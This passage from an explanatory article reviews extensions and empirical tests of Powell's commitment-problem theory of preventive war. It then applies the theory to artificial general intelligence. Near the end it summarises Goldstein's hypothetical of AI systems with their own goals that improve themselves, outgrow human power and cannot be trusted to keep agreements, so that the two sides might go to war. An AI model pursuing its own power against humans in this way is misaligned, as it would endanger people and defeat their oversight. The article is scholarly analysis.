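For very patient states, the longer condition simplifies to Powell's threshold, except that it uses the total rise in state 1's chance of winning instead of the rise in one period. If d is 0.2, a total rise of more than 25 percentage points is enough, however slowly it happens. This makes preventive war caused by growth much more plausible. It also connects Powell's work to the older power transition theory, which attributes major wars to long-term changes in states' relative power.

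The result depends heavily on patience and foresight. In the ten-period example, δ has to be above about 0.96, so if a period is a year, the states can discount the future by no more than about 4 per cent annually. A leader who cares mainly about the next election may well discount it more. Both states also have to know that the rise will continue for a decade.

Krainin also found that a shift may lead to war only after a delay. If state 1 will not start growing for several years, for instance, both states can benefit from peace in the meantime, and state 2 can attack just before the rise begins. A long peace during a foreseeable power shift is therefore weak evidence that the shift is harmless.

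### Hedging and trade barriers

A declining state often does not know what a rising state wants. It may learn little from the rising state's cooperation, because a hostile rising state has good reason to cooperate until it is strong enough to stop. Yoder (2019), in *Hedging for Better Bets*, showed how a declining state can learn more by hedging, which means partly containing the rising state without going to war. A hostile state then has less to gain by pretending to be friendly, because it meets some resistance even when it cooperates. This makes continued cooperation better evidence of good intentions.

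In Yoder's model, these signals are informative enough to avert preventive war even when the power shift is large. Rational states with compatible aims may still compete in limited ways, but the declining state starts a preventive war only if it knows that the two states' aims are incompatible. This agrees with Powell's reading of Britain's decision to fight in 1939.

Liu and Wen (2021), in *Inefficient Peace or Preventive War?*, found that a rising state may prevent an attack by keeping the stakes small. In their model, a rising and a declining state bargain over the gains from a shared market. The rising state can remove a trade barrier that reduces those gains, and the declining state can start a war, which Liu and Wen interpret mainly as a trade war. The result depends on the assumption that a war would prevent the rising state from ever removing the barrier, so the winner would get a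 less valuable market.

Suppose that an open market yields 1 per period, δ is 0.95, and the declining state's chance of winning is about to fall from 0.7 to 0.3. A trade war would cost it a one-time 2. If the market is already open, the declining state can expect 12 from a war now and at most 4.8 from peace, so it fights. If the barrier reduces the market's yield to 0.3, war is worth only 2.2 to the declining state and peace at least 3.8, so it does not fight. The rising state can safely remove the barrier after the shift in power. But the barrier has to reduce the yield by a lot, because the declining state would still fight if the yield were only halved.

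Liu and Wen use the model to interpret trade between the United States and China. They argue that trade barriers discouraged conflict until China joined the World Trade Organization in December 2001, and that removing them helped cause the trade war that the United States began in 2018. The order of events fits their argument, but more than sixteen years passed between China's accession and the trade war, and much else changed in that time.

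Two later models describe other ways out of the commitment problem. In a 2021 model by Schram, the declining state uses low-level conflict to slow its rival's rise. In a 2022 model, Krainin and colleagues found that opening the capital market to rival states can solve the problem, much as Powell's footnote had suggested.

### Commitment problems without a power shift

In *Stall Wars*, Spaniel, Bils and Judd (2020) found a commitment problem that can arise even when the distribution of power does not change. A side that expects to lose may still fight if it can hold on to something valuable while the war lasts. Their example is Sri Lanka, where the Tamil Tigers governed territory for more than two decades before the government defeated them.

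Unlike the standard model, this one assumes that a war takes time and allows one side to be more patient than the other. Suppose a patient government (δ = 0.95) faces impatient rebels (δ = 0.7). A war would last five periods and cost each side 0.05 per period. The rebels would hold 80 per cent of the territory during the war, but the government would have a 90 per cent chance of eventually winning all of it. The government cares a great deal about the eventual victory and will accept no less than 73 per cent of the territory. The rebels care mostly about the next few periods and will concede at most 36 per cent.

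Both would prefer a deal in which the rebels kept their 80 per cent for five periods and then handed over most of it. But when the handover came due, the rebels would rather fight and hold on for another five periods, so the government has no reason to accept the deal. War happens only if the fighting would last a moderate length of time. If fighting settled the dispute at once, both sides would agree to give the government 90 per cent. If it took fifty periods, the government would accept 21 per cent, and the rebels would concede up to 25 per cent.

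Powell's inefficiency condition does not explain such a war, because power never shifts. Spaniel and colleagues see a closer parallel in his account of indivisible stakes. Powell had accepted in his handbook chapter that shifting power is only one possible source of commitment problems, and that its practical importance was still an open question.

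## Tests of the theory and its use in writing about AI

Powell's condition compares how much power is about to shift with how much a war would destroy. Both are hard to observe. Figures on armies and economic output show how strong states were, but a declining state attacks because of how strong it expects its rival to become. If the attack succeeds, the rival never reaches that strength, so the figures don't include the shift that caused the war.

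Arming can also hide a shift. If a state offsets an economic shock by spending more of its income on the army, as Powell noted it might, a researcher who measures military strength will find no shift, while one who measures economic output will find a shift that had little effect on power. Bargains of the kind Chadefaux described cause a similar problem, because researchers will see only peace and stable power afterward, even if the rival originally feared a large shift.

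### Evidence from legislatures and civil wars

Powell reviewed the evidence in his handbook chapter and acknowledged its limits. The strongest statistical support he found came from American state legislatures.

In a study Powell cited, de Figueiredo examined the line-item veto, which lets a governor strike single items out of a spending bill. He argued that a party that usually wins the governorship but seldom the legislature has a reason to create this veto when it does control the legislature. Its legislators can expect to lose control soon, and the veto makes it harder for their successors to undo their policies. If the party usually won both, its legislators would have little reason to give power to a governor who might disagree with them about spending. De Figueiredo found support for this argument.

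He and Vanden Bergh also studied administrative procedure acts, which require state agencies to follow rules on matters such as public notice and judicial review when they make policy. Democrats were more likely to pass these acts when they thought their control of the legislature was temporary. In both studies, a party that expected to lose power accepted losses to protect its policies, much as a declining state accepts the losses of war.

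Legislatures suit this kind of test because a small change in votes can shift a great deal of power. A party with 51 of 100 seats loses control of the chamber if it loses two of them. But Powell saw that this also limits what the studies can show about war. A few seats matter so much only because everyone accepts majority rule, and rival armies have no such rule. Where institutions are weak, large and sudden shifts in power must have other causes.

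Powell suggested that shifts in power might come from third parties. If an outside power changes sides, the balance between the two opponents can change at once. Fearon and Laitin examined this by studying in detail 30 civil wars chosen at random from the 139 that had begun since 1945. They found that changes in foreign support for one side were associated with the end of the fighting. Most of these changes did not seem to be reactions to events in the war that would have ended it anyway.

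Fearon and Laitin chose the cases at random, so they could not pick wars that suited the argument. But their result is about how wars end, and rebels who lose their foreign backer may stop fighting simply because they have been beaten. The result supports the claim that power can shift quickly between two armed opponents, the part of the theory Powell found hardest to defend. It does not show that anyone started or continued a war because they expected such a shift.

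Powell called the emphasis on commitment problems a research "bet" based on limited evidence. No theorem rules out private information as a cause of long wars, and in some models it delays agreement for a long time. He also suggested how the two explanations might fit together. Early in a conflict, each side may not know what would satisfy the other. If an opponent can be satisfied, the other side learns this fairly soon and the war is short. Wars last long when one side has become confident that it cannot satisfy its opponent, or is unwilling to. If this is right, evidence from the outbreak of wars will tend to understate the importance of commitment problems, and evidence from long wars will tend to overstate it.

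### Forecasting shifts in power

Bell and Johnson (2015), in *Shifting Power, Commitment Problems, and Preventive War*, built a statistical model to forecast states' future power. They used its forecasts, rather than observed power, to test whether expected shifts lead to war. When one state's expected future chance of winning a war against another rose, the other became more likely to start a war against it.

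Bell and Johnson found that the declining state was more likely to attack. This agrees with Powell's model, in which the declining state has reason to start a war. A finding only that wars are more common when power is shifting would fit several theories, including power transition theory, which usually expects the rising state to attack.

The forecasts are still only a substitute for what leaders believed. A government may overestimate a rival's growth or fail to notice it, and an accurate forecast will then misrepresent what the government expected. Bell and Johnson also tested a looser condition than Powell's, namely whether war becomes more likely as the expected shift grows, not whether it follows once the shift exceeds what war would destroy. Their result does not rule out an informational problem either, since a fast-growing state may also be harder for its rival to assess.

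### Twelve great-power shifts

Many large shifts in power pass without a war. Germany fought Russia in 1914 partly because it feared Russian growth, but Russia had not attacked Germany in the 1870s and 1880s, when Russia was falling behind. Lee (2006), in *When Are Power Shifts Dangerous?*, tried to explain the difference by comparing twelve shifts between great powers from 1860 to 1945. In each case, the weaker state's economic output changed by at least 20 per cent relative to the stronger state's over about a decade, and the declining state's planners regarded the rising state as their main enemy in the region.

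Lee attributed the difference to the declining state's military strategy. In a strategy of attrition, an army wears down the enemy's main force in a series of battles. In a strategy of manoeuvre, it goes around or breaks through the enemy's defences and attacks the command and communications behind them, as Germany did in France in 1940. Lee argued that manoeuvre makes preventive war more likely, partly because it offers a quick victory with few losses, but the opportunity may disappear as the rising state grows and can afford enough troops to close the gaps in its defences. Manoeuvre also relies on surprise, so the rising state tends to underestimate the danger and offer too little to prevent an attack.

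| Declining state | Rising state | Period | Declining state's strategy | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| France | Germany | 1860–1870 | Manoeuvre | Declining state began war |
| Japan | Russia | 1880–1904 | Manoeuvre | Declining state began war |
| Germany | Russia | 1890–1914 | Manoeuvre | Declining state began war |
| Germany | Soviet Union | 1925–1941 | Manoeuvre | Declining state began war |
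| Japan | United States | 1933–1941 | Manoeuvre | Declining state began war |
| Austria | Russia | 1890–1914 | Attrition | Declining state began war |
| France | Germany | 1880–1914 | Attrition | Rising state began war |
| Britain | Germany | 1890–1914 | Attrition | Rising state began war |
| France | Germany | 1929–1939 | Attrition | Rising state began war |
| Britain | Germany | 1925–1939 | Attrition | Rising state began war |
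| Britain | United States | 1860–1914 | Attrition | Peace |
| Russia | Germany | 1870–1890 | Attrition | Peace |

All five declining states with a manoeuvre strategy started a war, as Lee predicted. He also predicted that shifts would pass peacefully when the declining state had only an attrition strategy, but this was wrong in five of seven cases. Overall, his theory correctly predicted both whether there would be a war and who would start it in seven of the twelve cases. The three rival theories he tested were right in four, three and two cases, and he estimated that random guessing would get about three right. Power transition theory did worst. The rising state started the war in only two of the six cases where it caught up with or overtook its rival.

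These numbers are weaker evidence than they seem because the cases are not independent. The ten pairs that went to war fought in only four wars, and four of those pairs fought in the First World War. Lee also selected pairs in which the declining state already saw its rival as its main enemy, so we can infer little from the high proportion of wars about how dangerous power shifts are in general.

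Some of Lee's judgments about who started a war are also debatable. Lee counts Germany as starting the wars with Britain in 1914 and 1939, although Britain declared war both times. Lee's table therefore lists Britain in 1939 as the victim of an attack by the rising state, whereas Powell uses it as his main example of a government choosing to fight without much uncertainty.

Lee did not test Powell's condition, but his explanation is largely compatible with it. A strategy expected to bring victory with few losses lowers d, the fraction of the benefits that war destroys. For very patient states, a preventive war requires a shift of about 43 percentage points in the chance of winning if d is 0.3, but only about 11 points if a manoeuvre strategy lowers d to 0.1. The expected shift is also larger if the state expects to lose the option of using that strategy.

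This could explain how modest economic changes lead to war. Suppose two states have equal economies and each state's chance of winning equals its share of their combined output. If one state's economy grows 20 per cent relative to the other's, its chance of winning rises only from 50 to about 55 per cent. That change alone would rarely meet Powell's condition, but it might ruin a plan of attack that depends on a weak point in the enemy's defences.

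The effect of surprise is an informational problem, however. Fearon used Japan's secrecy about its plans in 1904 as his example of such a problem, but Lee lists the same war as an attack by a declining state. Both may be right, so it is hard to use the case as evidence for one mechanism over the other.

### Artificial intelligence and the size of the shift

Several writers have recently applied the theory to artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can match or exceed humans at a broad range of tasks. If AGI shifted power much faster than ordinary economic growth does, Powell's early doubt about the speed of such shifts would apply less.

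The philosopher Simon Goldstein makes the most direct argument for a fast shift in power in *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* He considers a conflict between humans and AI systems that have roughly human-level power and their own goals. He expects the AI systems to gain power relative to humans because their performance improves predictably with more data and computing power, some abilities appear suddenly, and AI may increasingly be used to improve AI. Humans could not trust such systems to keep an agreement once they were stronger, so humans might attack before that happened.

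Goldstein gives reasons to expect a large and rapid shift, but he assumes that more capable systems would be more likely to win a war. Powell's condition requires comparing the shift with what the war would destroy, which Goldstein does not do. He also sees no obvious compromise over whether AI systems may improve themselves, since even limited improvement would shift power a little. But Fearon found that two sides can bargain over power when it changes in small steps. Goldstein's argument about abilities that appear suddenly is stronger, and he cites Fearon's result in making it.

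Fearon expects smaller and slower shifts, at least between states with nuclear weapons. In his chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), by Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, he argues that AGI is unlikely to let one nuclear power disarm another. A disarming attack would require thousands of uncertain steps to succeed, and nobody could test it beforehand. Near-perfect missile defences would not be enough either, because a rival could smuggle bombs into the country. Even with a brilliant weapon design, a state would need time to build factories, train units and produce working equipment. Fearon is more worried about pre-emptive war, in a crisis where each side fears that the other will strike first. Perry World House's *International Security and Artificial General Intelligence* argues similarly that even a perfect intelligence would struggle to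 win easy victories in conventional war, because opponents adapt.

In Powell's model, it matters a great deal whether AGI could give a state a decisive strategic advantage, meaning lasting dominance over every rival. The basic model assumes that war is equally destructive now and later. If war would destroy more than half of the benefits, as a full nuclear war presumably would, then for very patient states no shift is large enough to meet the condition. But a state with a decisive advantage could win a later war with almost no destruction. Suppose that δ is 0.95, so that the whole stream of benefits is worth 20, and that state 1 will be able to take everything in the next period without any destruction. Peace can then give state 2 at most the current period's benefits, worth 1. If state 2 has an even chance of winning a war now, and the war would destroy 80 per cent of the benefits, fighting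 is worth 2, so state 2 would choose war.

### Preventive attack and promises of restraint

In *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, a study for the research organization RAND, Burdette and Demelash (2025) start from a radical shift in power and ask how states would respond. They conclude from three scenarios that the probability of war is low in absolute terms, but they think an attack to preserve a monopoly on AGI is more likely than one to prevent a monopoly. This fits Powell's model, in which a state that is ahead but expects its rival to catch up is a declining state, and it may be able to fight with few losses while its lead lasts.

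Besides the shift itself, their framework covers how well a preventive attack would work, what it would cost and whether leaders think conflict with the rival is inevitable. Goldstein's argument about power shifts leaves out the cost of war. The risk of such an attack is highest if leaders expect AGI to bring explosive growth and decisive, lasting military advantages. Clark (2025), in *Import AI 430*, his newsletter on AI research, saw a dilemma because telling policymakers how powerful AI may become could itself make an attack more likely.

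In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) focus on the inability to commit, citing Powell's 2006 article. They ask how the United States could convince its adversaries that it would not use powerful AI to threaten their survival. They doubt that a decisive advantage is technically possible, but they think adversaries might fear one enough to attack.

Sacrifices made in advance to show peaceful intentions would not provide much reassurance. An aggressive government would make them too, because it has even more to gain than a peaceful one from not being attacked before it is dominant. Concern for its reputation may not restrain it either, since a dominant state would have less reason to care what others thought. The government's aims might also change once it had that much power.

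The United States could instead limit its AI systems' abilities or make them refuse certain requests, which resembles Chadefaux's bargains over power. But developers cannot yet make such refusals reliable, and adversaries would have to be sure that the United States had no secret systems. Even a system without dangerous abilities might contribute to research that led to new weapons.

Patell and Guest are more hopeful if adversaries doubt that a decisive advantage is possible, or that the United States would abuse one, because such adversaries need less reassurance to refrain from attacking. Uncertainty could therefore help keep the peace in this case, whereas in the standard informational models it makes war possible.
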